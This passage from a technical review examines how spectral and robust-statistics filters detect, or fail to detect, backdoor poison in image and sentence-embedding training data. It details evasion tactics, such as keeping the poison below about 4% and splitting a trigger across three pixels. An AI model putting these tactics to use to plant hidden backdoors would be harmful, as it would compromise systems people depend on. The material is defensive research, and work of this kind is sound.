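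The results on images were similar. The clean data was pictures of cats from CIFAR-10, the contamination was pictures of dogs, and the features came from four pretrained networks, including a ResNet-50 with 2,048 dimensions. With 1,000 images in total, QUE nearly matched the clean mean, and the eigenvalue filter failed with every network. On GloVe vectors, an older kind of word embedding that gives a word the same vector in every sentence, the eigenvalue filter did not fail, but it only matched the sample mean. QUE did better in 200 and 300 dimensions but still did much worse than the clean mean.

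QUE's success on the sentences depended on an extra rule, early halting, which stops the filter once it has deleted more than twice the expected share of outliers, regardless of the largest variance. Without this rule, QUE became significantly worse than the sample mean on both MiniLM and BERT, and its results varied much more from run to run. Anderson and Phillips kept the rule in all their image tests, so their results do not show whether QUE needs it for images.

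Early halting hardly helped the eigenvalue filter, probably because that filter deletes so many points at a time. QUE removes 5% of the points per round when the user expects 10% outliers, so a halt after 20% stops it in the fifth round. The eigenvalue filter deletes every point beyond a cut-off that it derives from a standard Gaussian. In a direction with 50 times the expected variance, its first round would delete at least 40% of clean Gaussian data, and halting afterwards does not restore those points.

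Deleting fewer points per round only partly fixes the eigenvalue filter. When Anderson and Phillips made it delete 5% per round as well, it matched or beat the sample mean on the uncontaminated sentences but was still mostly worse on the contaminated ones. The filter's scores are therefore also a problem. It ranks points along one direction, which in real features often reflects variation in the clean data, while QUE combines many directions.

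With early halting, QUE in effect deletes a fixed number of examples, like the spectral signature filter. The user's guess at the poison fraction then determines when filtering stops, which was meant to be the variance threshold's role. In simulations with 20% outliers, QUE with halting performed worse when the guess was too low but not when it was too high.

An accurate mean is also a poor guide to which examples the filter deleted. Halting changed the result on the uncontaminated MiniLM and BERT vectors, so the filter must have reached the halt. By then it had deleted more than a fifth of the genuine sentences, yet the mean had hardly moved. Deleting clean points on opposite sides of the centre leaves the mean in place. That is a success for a statistician estimating the mean, but a defender has lost a fifth of the training data when there was no poison to remove.

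### Heavy tails and clusters in simulated data

Embeddings differ from a Gaussian in several ways at once, so Anderson and Phillips also simulated clean data of known shape. They placed the outliers in a tight group, kept the rescaling step and stopped QUE early.

| Clean data | Result |
|---|---|
| Multivariate t, 3 degrees of freedom | Both filters beat the average of the clean points; the eigenvalue filter beat QUE |
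| Independent Laplace coordinates | Both filters nearly matched the average of the clean points |
| Independent Poisson coordinates | Almost the same as with Gaussian data |
| Three equal Gaussian groups in a row | QUE erratic; the eigenvalue filter worse as contamination grew |

The t-distribution has the heaviest tails in the table, with an infinite fourth moment, yet the filters did better on it than Gaussian theory would suggest. The sample mean is a poor estimator for such data because a few extreme points can shift it substantially. The filters improve the estimate of the mean by deleting these points, even though they are clean data.

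Anderson and Phillips attribute the different result for the Laplace data to its lighter, exponential tails. The two distributions also differ in that the same points are extreme in every direction in a multivariate t, whereas the Laplace coordinates are independent. The SwinV2-B features that Müller and Hein measured vary widely in length, so they resemble the t-distribution more.

The three groups did the most harm, although each was perfectly Gaussian. Their centres were the points whose coordinates all equal −1, 0 and 1, and the outliers lay around the point whose coordinates all equal 2. Even without the outliers, the spacing of the groups makes the variance along the line through their centres about 200 times the average, so the data cannot satisfy the stopping rule while all three groups are present. Anderson and Phillips suggest that the filters may have removed one clean group entirely.

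As outliers replace clean points, the overall average moves towards the outliers. When outliers make up more than 25% of the data, the clean group at −1 is farther from the average than they are, so a filter that scores points along the line deletes that group first.

### Poison hidden by clean variance

A filter that deletes a fixed number of examples cannot run away in this manner, but it can delete the wrong ones. The spectral signature filter finds poison only if the poison determines the direction of largest variance. The bird class measured by Tran and colleagues shows how much poison that takes. The largest clean variance was 285, the clean variance along the poison's shift was at most 99, and the squared shift was 4,642. A poison fraction ε therefore takes over the top direction when

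99 + 4,642 ε > 285,

which means a fraction of at least 4%, or about 210 images added to 5,000. This ignores the poisoned images' own scatter and assumes that a smaller attack shifts its images equally far.

The results fit this estimate. In what appears to be the same attack, the filter removed 493 of 500 poisoned images, but only 193 of 250. Hayase and colleagues saw a steeper decline when they took images of trucks that contained a single coloured pixel and labelled them as deer. The filter removed 471 of 500 poisoned images, 103 of 250 and none of 125.

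An attacker can also hide many poisoned images from the filter by dividing them among several marks. In a three-pixel attack, each poisoned training image carries one of three different pixels, and the attacker puts all three on an image at test time. The features of the poisoned training images form separate groups, each of which adds less variance than one large group would. With 500 poisoned images, about 167 per pixel, the filter removed 147, and the retrained network still put 97% of the marked test images into the attacker's class.

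With 125 or fewer poisoned images, the filter removed none of them in any of the 20 pixel and periodic attacks on the deer class. Random deletion would do better. When 125 of the 5,125 images are poisoned, the filter deletes 187, and a random 187 would include four or five poisoned ones on average. The filter deletes images from the two ends of the clean class, and the poisoned images are near the middle.

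In the single-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, the backdoor worked on 62.7% of marked test images before filtering and 83.4% afterwards. Hayase and colleagues conclude that the filter strengthened the backdoor by removing clean data, but their other results make this doubtful. The deletions raised the poison fraction only from 2.4% to 2.5%. They retrained one network per defence, and results vary a lot between training runs. In a three-pixel attack with 250 poisoned images, the filter again removed no poison, yet the backdoor's success rate fell from 90.8% to 36.7%.

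They also ran the 125-image single-pixel attack on nine other pairs of classes, and the backdoor's success never rose by more than half a percentage point. The filter clearly removed none of the poisoned images, but the 62.7% figure may have come from a training run that was unlucky for the attacker, since the network they retrained after activation clustering reached 84.2%.

Variance in the clean data was masking the signal from the poisoned images. Without whitening, SPECTRE removed none of these 125 images in Hayase and colleagues' comparison. It removed 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening. All three versions used the QUE score, so the better score did not help on its own.

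Robust whitening made less difference when the poison consisted of correctly labelled deer images. With 125 images altered by small adversarial changes, SPECTRE removed one without whitening and all 125 with either ordinary or robust whitening. With 250 or more such images, it removed them all even without whitening. The ordinary covariance sufficed here, probably because the poison stood out in directions where it had added little variance.

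The number of poisoned images a filter misses matters more than the share it removes. The table shows the nine other pairs of classes with 500 single-pixel images, ordered by how many poisoned images the spectral signature filter missed.

| Poisoned images and their label | Left by spectral signatures | Backdoor success afterwards | Left by SPECTRE | Backdoor success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
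| Cats as ships | 9 | 0.4% | 0 | 0.3% |
| Ships as frogs | 9 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.0% |
| Horses as aeroplanes | 41 | 4.4% | 0 | 0.9% |
| Dogs as cats | 77 | 35.7% | 5 | 7.2% |
| Birds as dogs | 83 | 68.2% | 7 | 2.6% |
| Aeroplanes as trucks | 103 | 65.5% | 4 | 0.2% |
| Deer as cars | 217 | 99.4% | 0 | 0.1% |
| Frogs as birds | 238 | 98.1% | 3 | 1.4% |
| Cars as horses | 305 | 93.3% | 0 | 0.1% |

In two of these attacks, the filter removed more than half of the poison, but the backdoor worked as well as before. The network, trigger and amount of poison were the same in every attack, so the filter's usefulness depended only on the classes. SPECTRE succeeded against all nine attacks but was less reliable when the attacker used three pixels. For aeroplanes labelled as trucks, it left 126 of 500 poisoned images, and the backdoor still worked on 57.6% of test images.

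The spectral signature filter is also weak on datasets other than CIFAR-10. *PiDAn* (2022) reports that the filter removed less than 50% of the poison on ImageNet and less than 30% on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. Backdoor attacks still succeeded at high rates on the retrained networks, as expected from the table.

### What it costs to delete clean examples

Judged by average accuracy, deleting clean images seems to do little harm. With 500 poisoned images, the filter of Tran and colleagues deletes about 15% of the CIFAR-10 training set, nearly all of it clean, yet test accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) found much the same for CLIP, where a new model trained without the 10% of captioned images with the highest outlier scores was about as accurate on clean images as before.

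Average accuracy can barely change even when accuracy on a small group falls sharply. If a rare kind of bird makes up 1% of the test images and accuracy on it falls by 20 percentage points, average accuracy falls by 0.2 points, which is less than the usual difference between two training runs. Deleting the ends of a class along one direction can remove all of one group and almost none of another, whereas deleting 15% of the class at random would remove about 15% of every group.

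Researchers have measured this bias in outlier detection itself. *FairOD* (2020) shows that detectors flag members of minority groups too often, and that the smaller group's outlier scores rise as the difference in group size grows. Detectors flag what is statistically rare, which by definition includes members of a small group.

Evidence on accuracy comes mainly from data pruning, which deletes training examples to save computing time. *DRoP* (2024) criticises the field for judging methods only by average performance. Its method sets a quota for each class based on the network's errors, then deletes at random within the class. This balanced average and worst-class accuracy better than methods that pick individual examples. *RCAP* (2026) likewise argues that pruning methods with strong averages do worse on hard or minority groups, such as cats and dogs in CIFAR-10. Pruning methods delete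 the examples that seem to teach the network least, whereas poison filters delete outliers. These results therefore show that selective deletion can hurt some groups, but not how much a poison filter would hurt them.

Unequal class sizes add to the risk. A defender who expects up to 500 poisoned images and deletes 750 from every class would erase any class with fewer than 750 images. *RPP* (2026) finds that imbalanced datasets are more vulnerable to backdoors at the same poison rate and that existing defences work less well on them.

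Some filters also delete many clean examples when the data contains no poison. *GradSentry* tested several filters on clean question-answering data for fine-tuning language models. One clustering-based filter, GraCeFul, kept only 52% of the examples in one dataset, and another, CUBE, kept 57% in a different one. The filter that *GradSentry* proposes kept 97% on average and 89% in its worst case.

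*TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for image-text data, acknowledges that unequal removal rates across data sources can change the make-up of the remaining data. It therefore reports how much clean data the filter removes, including on datasets without poison. These figures are useful, but they do not measure what the network can no longer do. No published study appears to retrain a network on poison-filtered data and then report accuracy on rare subgroups within a class.

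A defender can lose fewer clean images by deleting only from the class under attack. Hayase and colleagues identify that class first, so in an attack with 500 images SPECTRE deletes about 250 clean images instead of more than 7,000. They also varied the number of deletions in three pixel attacks. Once SPECTRE had deleted as many images as the attacker had added, further deletions removed almost no more poison. The customary extra 50% was therefore almost all clean images.

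### Do filters work outside their theory?

Filters often succeed even when their assumptions do not hold, so a defender might argue that the assumptions matter little. The bird and cat data in Tran and colleagues' experiments did not meet the condition of their lemma, but the filter still worked. SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison in most attacks with far fewer examples than its theorem requires.

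*Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020) proposes deleting extreme inputs before fitting a linear model. The method's guarantee requires bounded fourth moments, but in one experiment where the data had infinite fourth moments, deleting 10 of 200 points still made two standard methods considerably more accurate.

As the reply says, the theorems give sufficient conditions. A filter can work on heavy-tailed features if the poison lies far enough out, and poison can still go undetected in a light-tailed class. But the estimation results do not show that a filter can find poison. The regression experiment contained no corrupted data, so every deleted point was genuine, and part of the improvement on the t-distribution also came from deleting genuine points. Deleting genuine extremes makes an estimate more stable, but it does not help a defender find 125 particular images.

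The successes in removing poison are more relevant, but a defender cannot predict them. In the nine single-pixel attacks with 500 images, the spectral signature filter removed between 39% and 98% of the poison, and a defender who does not know which images are poisoned cannot directly tell how much was removed. Measuring the clean features can warn of failure beforehand. For the deer class, for example, a large clean variance along the top direction would have shown that a small attack could stay hidden.

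It is less clear whether heavy tails or subclasses cause such failures. No published study appears to have deliberately varied the tail weight or subclass structure of clean features and measured how much poison a filter then removes. Anderson and Phillips varied both, but they measured the error of the mean.

Tran and colleagues ran the closest test. They merged the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10 into one "pets" class and added marked cars to it. The filter removed every poisoned image in all eight of these attacks, which used 5% or 10% poison. It had left up to 24 poisoned images when they added marked cars to the cat class alone. In the reverse attack, where they labelled marked pets as cars, it left at most 6.

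This is evidence that a mixed class need not defeat the filter, but cats and dogs are an easy case because the features of similar subclasses tend to overlap. Tran and colleagues did not report how far apart the features of the two groups were, so the test does not show how the filter would perform with a distant subclass.

The missing experiment would take little compute, since the filtering step needs no new networks. A researcher could take the features of a poisoned class, multiply each clean example's deviation from the average by a random factor to make the tails heavier, and run the filter again. Keeping the largest clean variance fixed would separate the effect of heavier tails from that of greater overall spread. To imitate subclasses, the researcher could move a chosen share of the clean examples a set distance in one direction.

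## Changing the features or the estimator so that less is assumed

A defender whose features violate a filter's assumptions can change the features or use an estimator that assumes less. Each fix addresses one kind of violation and can make another worse. Most of the evidence for these fixes comes from tasks other than detecting poisoned data, such as recognising anomalous images.

### Scaling features to unit length

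The simplest fix is for networks whose feature vectors vary widely in length. Müller and Hein divide every feature vector by its length, then compute the class averages and the shared covariance as before. They tested this on 44 pretrained ImageNet networks. The table gives their measure of how much the class covariances differ. It also gives the share of anomalous images that the Mahalanobis detector accepted with its threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, averaged over five sets of anomalies.

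| Network | Covariance difference, before and after | Anomalous images accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26, 0.12 | 41.6%, 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24, 0.15 | 39.8%, 32.5% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 0.05, 0.05 | 25.7%, 28.3% |
| Average of 44 networks | – | 42.5%, 34.9% |

Scaling improved detection in 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were augreg transformers, and their feature lengths already varied about as much as a Gaussian model predicts, so a defender should measure the lengths before scaling them. Scaling closed only part of the gap between the two ViT-B/16 checkpoints. The augreg2 figure fell from 54.2% to 38.2%, compared with 25.7% for augreg without scaling.

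For SwinV2-B, the drop from 0.26 to 0.12 means that the typical difference between a class's variance and the shared variance fell from 51% to 35%. The pooled QQ plots also became straighter, partly because the class variances became more equal, which reduced their contribution to the excess kurtosis from 0.78 to 0.36.

More equal variances also spread the false alarms over more classes. When the detector rejected 5% of normal test images, the rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 after. This matters for any filter that uses one covariance for all classes, because such a filter deletes the most data from the classes with the widest spread. In all six networks that Shin and Kim measured, classes with a wider spread tended to have higher error rates (rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.64), so the filter would delete the most data from classes that the network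 already classifies poorly.

Scaling removes a random factor that multiplies the whole feature, but not one that multiplies only the deviation from the class average. To remove the second kind, the defender must first subtract a robust estimate of the class average, then divide the remainder by its length. Statisticians call the result the spatial sign. Every example then lies at distance 1 from the centre, so poisoned examples can stand out only if many of them point the same way.

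#### What the length can reveal

Scaling also discards any information about an image contained in the feature's length. Suppose the average clean feature has length 80 and the average poisoned feature lies 68 units away from it. If the shift is at right angles to the clean average, the two averages point in directions 40 degrees apart, and scaling preserves most of the difference. If the poisoned features point in the same direction as the clean ones but are longer, scaling makes the two averages coincide.

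In some networks, feature length is informative. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, trained an image encoder without labels and then fitted a classifier to its features. The classifier was correct on 76.7% of all ImageNet validation images and on 91.8% of the tenth with the longest features. Length alone distinguished ImageNet photographs from galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.95, but it did not detect mild blur or changes of contrast. In SwinV2-B, by contrast, differences in length mostly caused detection errors.

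Das and Chaudhari also found that ambiguous images, such as those with a small or partly hidden object, tend to have short features. Scaling stretches short features the most. If a feature is half as long as usual, scaling doubles its random scatter relative to that of other images, which can turn a clean but ambiguous image into an outlier.

A defender can keep both signals by filtering the scaled features and checking the original lengths separately. Each length is a single number, so a median and a QQ plot are enough to check them.

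### Assuming only bounded covariance

If the tails are heavy, the defender can use a guarantee that does not require light ones. In their 2020 work on stability, Diakonikolas and colleagues assume only that the clean data has a finite covariance Σ. The attacker has corrupted a share ε of n examples. They prove that any algorithm that relies only on stability estimates the mean with an error of at most order

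√(tr(Σ) log r / n) + √(λ₁ε) + √(λ₁ log(1/τ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − τ. Here λ₁ is the largest clean variance and r is the effective rank. The first term is sampling error, the second comes from the poison, and the third grows slowly as the defender demands more certainty.

The defender has to supply a limit on ε but does not need to know λ₁. For example, projected gradient descent, one of the methods Anderson and Phillips tested, adjusts a weight on each example to make the largest variance as small as possible. It caps each weight so that it cannot rely on only a few examples. It never compares the variance with a fixed threshold, so a wrong threshold cannot make it delete most of the class.

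The bound depends on the trace and the effective rank rather than the number of dimensions, so a class with a steep spectrum needs far fewer examples here than whitening would require. For the 5,500 bird images of Tran and colleagues, with a largest clean variance of 285 and 500 poisoned images, the sampling term would be 1.8 units and the poison term 5.1 if the effective rank were 20 and the constants were 1. Requiring a failure probability of one in a million would add only 0.8 units.

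But the poison moved the average of that class by only 6.2 units, so the guarantee is hardly better than the plain average. With 125 poisoned images at the same distance, the plain average would be off by 1.7 units, while the guarantee's poison term alone allows an error of 2.6 units. An estimate can therefore satisfy the guarantee even if none of the poison has been removed from the data.

If features have roughly exponential tails, the defender can use an assumption weaker than Gaussian tails but stronger than bounded covariance. Diakonikolas and Kane give an error of order ε log(1/ε) for such data when the covariance is the identity. At ε = 9.1% and with a constant of 1, this is 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 for Gaussian tails and 0.30 for bounded covariance. To use this bound, the defender has to know the clean covariance well enough to whiten the features.

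Diakonikolas and colleagues also analyse a way to sharpen the bound. They divide the examples at random into groups, average each group and run the robust estimator on the averages. This removes the logarithm from the sampling term. It also makes the tails lighter, because averages are closer to Gaussian than single examples. But the error from the poison stays at order √ε even if the clean data is perfectly Gaussian.

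Grouping is also a poor way to decide which images to delete. If 500 of 5,500 images are poisoned and each group has five images, about 38% of the groups contain at least one poisoned image. Deleting those groups would remove about 32% of the clean images. A defender could instead use the group averages to estimate the mean and then score the images individually.

#### An older estimator on deep features

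*Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels* (2019) applied a much older robust estimator, the minimum covariance determinant, to deep network features. It addressed wrong labels in the training data rather than an attack. The method keeps the trained network but replaces its output layer with a classifier that models each class as a Gaussian, with one covariance shared by all classes. It also combines the results from several layers.

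For each class, the estimator searches for the subset of a given size whose covariance has the smallest determinant. The determinant is the product of the variances along the principal directions, so a subset with a small determinant fills little volume. Including mislabelled images that lie scattered far from the rest would increase this volume, so the estimator tends to leave them out.

This criterion can't rank subsets that have no more images than the features have dimensions, because their covariance matrices all have a determinant of zero. In an ImageNet class of 1,300 images with 2,048-dimensional features, this is true of every subset.

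Compressing the features removes the ties, but the estimator can still select the wrong subset. Suppose the clean features are Gaussian with variance 1 in each of 50 directions. One image in eleven is poisoned, and the poisoned images have the same scatter as the clean ones but are shifted by six standard deviations. The estimator must leave out one image in eleven. If it leaves out all the poison, the determinant is 1. If it keeps all the poison and leaves out the tenth of the clean images farthest from the centre, the determinant is about 0.64, because the variance shrinks slightly in all 50 directions. The criterion favours the smaller determinant and therefore the subset that contains the poison, although a projection onto the direction of the shift would easily expose it.

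### Using nearest neighbours instead of a density

To avoid assuming any particular shape, Shin and Kim score an image by its distance to the 100th nearest training image of the class that the network predicts. The table compares this score with three density models on the same residual features, using AUROC for telling the network's correct predictions from its errors. The mixture uses Gaussians with diagonal covariances, and its column shows the best result for up to 32 components.

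| Network | Shared covariance | Covariance per class | Mixture per class | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.728 | 0.748 | 0.740 | 0.747 |
| DINOv2 | 0.707 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.729 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.712 | 0.703 | 0.715 | 0.722 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.766 | 0.746 | 0.764 | 0.771 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.755 | 0.749 | 0.757 | 0.758 |
| Swin-B | 0.754 | 0.740 | 0.752 | 0.760 |

Nearest neighbours scored best on the four networks with heavier tails and came within 0.006 of the best score on the other two. The gains are small, and on Swin-B the method beat a shared covariance by only 0.006. Its practical benefit is that it can be used without first finding out which Gaussian model suits the network.

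Finding poisoned images is different because an attacker can plant neighbours. If 500 poisoned images form a tight cluster, the 100th nearest neighbour of each is another poisoned image close by, so the poisoned images look more typical of the class than the clean ones do. Using the 600th neighbour would expose the cluster, but it would also give high scores to any distinct clean subclass with fewer than 600 images.

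In many dimensions, poisoned images need not form a tight cluster. If features have Gaussian scatter of variance 1 in each of 4,096 directions and the poison is shifted by ten units, a poisoned image lies about 91.1 units from a clean one, while two clean images lie about 90.5 units apart. These distances vary by about 1 unit even among clean images, so the shift hardly shows in them.

With a reference set of trusted images, poisoned images would no longer have other planted images as neighbours, but such a small shift would be no easier to detect. The robust guarantees for filters rely on the relationship between a shift in the mean and an increase in the variance, which nearest-neighbour distances do not use.

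### Training a network to have Gaussian features

Another approach is to make the features Gaussian during training. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) trains image encoders without labels by having them predict the features of one view of an image, such as a crop, from another view. An encoder could solve this task trivially by giving every image the same features. LeJEPA prevents this with a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the features towards a Gaussian with mean zero and identity covariance. SIGReg projects each batch of features onto random directions and measures how far each projection is from a standard Gaussian.

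They chose this target to suit unknown later tasks, not to help with outliers. They prove that, for a fixed total variance, unequal variances make a linear model fitted to the features less stable and, for some tasks, more biased. They also show that the isotropic Gaussian is the distribution that minimises bias in nearest-neighbour and kernel predictions.

#### A Gaussian whole does not have Gaussian classes

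*Var-JEPA* (2026) points out that SIGReg acts on the distribution of all the features together. A poison filter needs assumptions about each class, and features that are Gaussian overall may not be Gaussian within each class. For example, if one label covers every value of a standard Gaussian between −1.5 and 1.5 and another label covers the rest, the second class consists of two separate clusters.

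The features of a useful network cannot be exactly Gaussian both within each class and across all classes combined. A mixture of different Gaussians is not Gaussian, so all the classes would have to share the same distribution, and the features would carry no information about the label.

A weaker property, a limit on how heavy the tails are, does carry over from the whole dataset to each class. A class cannot contain a larger number of extreme examples than the whole dataset, so if it makes up a share p of the data, the fraction of its examples beyond any given distance is at most 1/p times the fraction for the dataset. For example, if 50,000 images are split evenly into ten classes and their features follow a standard Gaussian overall, about three images are expected to lie more than four standard deviations out along a given direction, so no class is expected to have more than about three.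 The outermost 9.1% of a class lies on average at most 2.70 standard deviations from the overall mean, compared with 1.80 for a Gaussian. With 1,000 equal classes, the limit rises to 3.98.

These limits use the standard deviation of the whole dataset. If a class is ten times narrower than the dataset, an image four dataset standard deviations away is 40 class standard deviations away. If the dataset as a whole were Gaussian, that would therefore offer some support to the spectral signature filter, which works on the original scale, but little to a filter that whitens each class.

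#### Whether training reaches the target

Das and Chaudhari show that SIGReg enforces its target only weakly. They trained an encoder with 64-dimensional features on Tiny-ImageNet-200, a small dataset with 200 classes, and computed the participation ratio,

(tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²),

which equals the number of dimensions when all the variances are equal. After 200 epochs it had reached only 40.

They also searched for batches of 256 features that kept the penalty low while spanning only some of the 64 dimensions. Every such batch that spanned 48 dimensions passed the normality test behind SIGReg, as did 90% of those that spanned 32. Each random direction mixes directions that have variance with directions that have none, so the variance along it stays close to 1. In the 48-dimensional case, it typically differs from 1 by 0.10, while chance alone produces differences of 0.09 in a batch of 256. Larger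 batches help detect the missing dimensions, but testing more directions does not.

Their own penalty, PolarReg, controls the lengths and directions of the features separately. If the features meet both targets exactly, every eigenvalue of their second-moment matrix lies within 2/√d of 1, where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 256, that bound is 0.125. This condition applies to the whole dataset, so it also does not determine the shape of each class.

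Aghababaei-Harandi, Sportisse and Amini (2026), in *JEPAMatch*, argue that a single Gaussian for all the data conflicts with the separate clusters a classifier needs. After a warm-up, they subtract each class's mean from its features, assigning classes by the given labels and the network's confident predictions. A penalty then pushes the residuals towards a Gaussian whose standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.1 during training. The penalty appears to act on the residuals of all classes in a batch together, so individual classes could still deviate from that Gaussian.

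A more basic problem for a defender who trains this way on suspect data is that the images labelled "bird" include the poisoned ones, so the penalty pushes both clean and poisoned images towards a single Gaussian. Filters need the clean images to be close to Gaussian and the poisoned ones to stay apart from them. If the training succeeded completely, the class would pass every test of normality and the poison would no longer stand out.

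LeJEPA avoids part of this problem because it trains without labels. An attacker's false labels cannot influence the features, so aeroplanes mislabelled as birds should still have the features of aeroplanes. But if the attacker adds a faint pattern to correctly labelled bird images, training does not encourage the encoder to separate them from other bird images.

### What a small top eigenvalue certifies

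The defender can also check the filter's output using the stability argument for stopping a filter. If the largest remaining variance is 1 + λ, the filtered mean is within order δ + √(ελ) of the true mean. Diakonikolas and Kane extend this bound to weighted examples, provided the weighted data differs from the clean data by at most ε in total variation, so a filter can delete or down-weight some clean examples without invalidating the bound.

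The certificate requires stable clean data, but its proof uses only the lower limit on the clean data's variance. If the features have heavy tails, a few extreme images may account for much of the variance along some direction, and the variance can fall below that limit if the filter deletes them.

One part of the certificate holds for any clean distribution. Let Λ be the largest variance that remains, ε the share of poison that remains, and D the distance between the remaining clean and poisoned averages. That distance contributes ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line between them, and this cannot exceed Λ. The remaining poison therefore moves the mean by at most

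εD ≤ √(εΛ / (1 − ε)).

The only reason to assume anything about the clean data is to show that the clean examples the filter deleted did not matter much. For birds with Λ = 285 and a poison share of up to 9.1%, the limit is 5.3 units.

A small top eigenvalue certifies only that the poisoned images hardly move the mean, and many of them may remain. Suppose 125 poisoned images lie 68 units from the average of 5,000 clean bird images. They add about 110 to the variance in the direction of the shift, where the clean images contribute at most 99. If the poisoned images have little scatter of their own, the total is about 209, which is still below 285, the largest variance of the clean images in any direction. A filter that stops at 285 would therefore delete none of the poisoned images. The certificate would be correct, because the mean is off by only 1.7 units, but 125 poisoned images were enough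 for a working backdoor in the experiments of Hayase and colleagues.

To rule out poison, the defender would also have to know its minimum distance from the clean average. Even that may not help much, because if all poison lay at least 68 units away, a largest variance of 285 would rule out only poison shares above 6.6%.

### Choosing a repair from the measurements

The order of the steps matters because scaling changes both the covariance and the tails, and whitening changes the tails again. A defender should start with the lengths and repeat the measurements after each change. The table assumes that the defender has trusted clean examples from the class.

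| What the measurements show | Repair | Guarantee for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths vary much more than in matching Gaussian data | Scale to unit length and check the lengths separately | Depends on the new measurements |
| Very unequal variances, and enough examples after compression | Whiten with a robust covariance | The Gaussian rate, if the whitened features are close to Gaussian |
| Very unequal variances, but too few examples | Keep the original scale | σ√ε, where σ² is the largest clean variance |
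| Roughly exponential tails and a known covariance | Whiten, and set the thresholds for exponential tails | ε log(1/ε) |
| Heavier tails | Use a bounded-covariance estimator and limit the number of deletions | σ√ε |
| Distinct subclasses | Test how each cluster affects the network before deleting it | σ√ε, with a σ² that includes the subclasses |

Halting the QUE filter early, which rescued it on sentence embeddings, limits how many examples it deletes. This prevents a wrong threshold from removing the whole class, but it does not make the deleted examples more likely to be poison.

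The defender should then compare the guaranteed error with the shift that a plausible attack would cause, as in the bird example. If the guaranteed error is larger, the theorem holds but gives no protection, and the defender should claim no guarantee. The defender should also claim no guarantee when the class has far fewer examples than the theorem requires, or when there are no trusted examples and the suspect data has heavy tails that could come from either the clean images or the poison.
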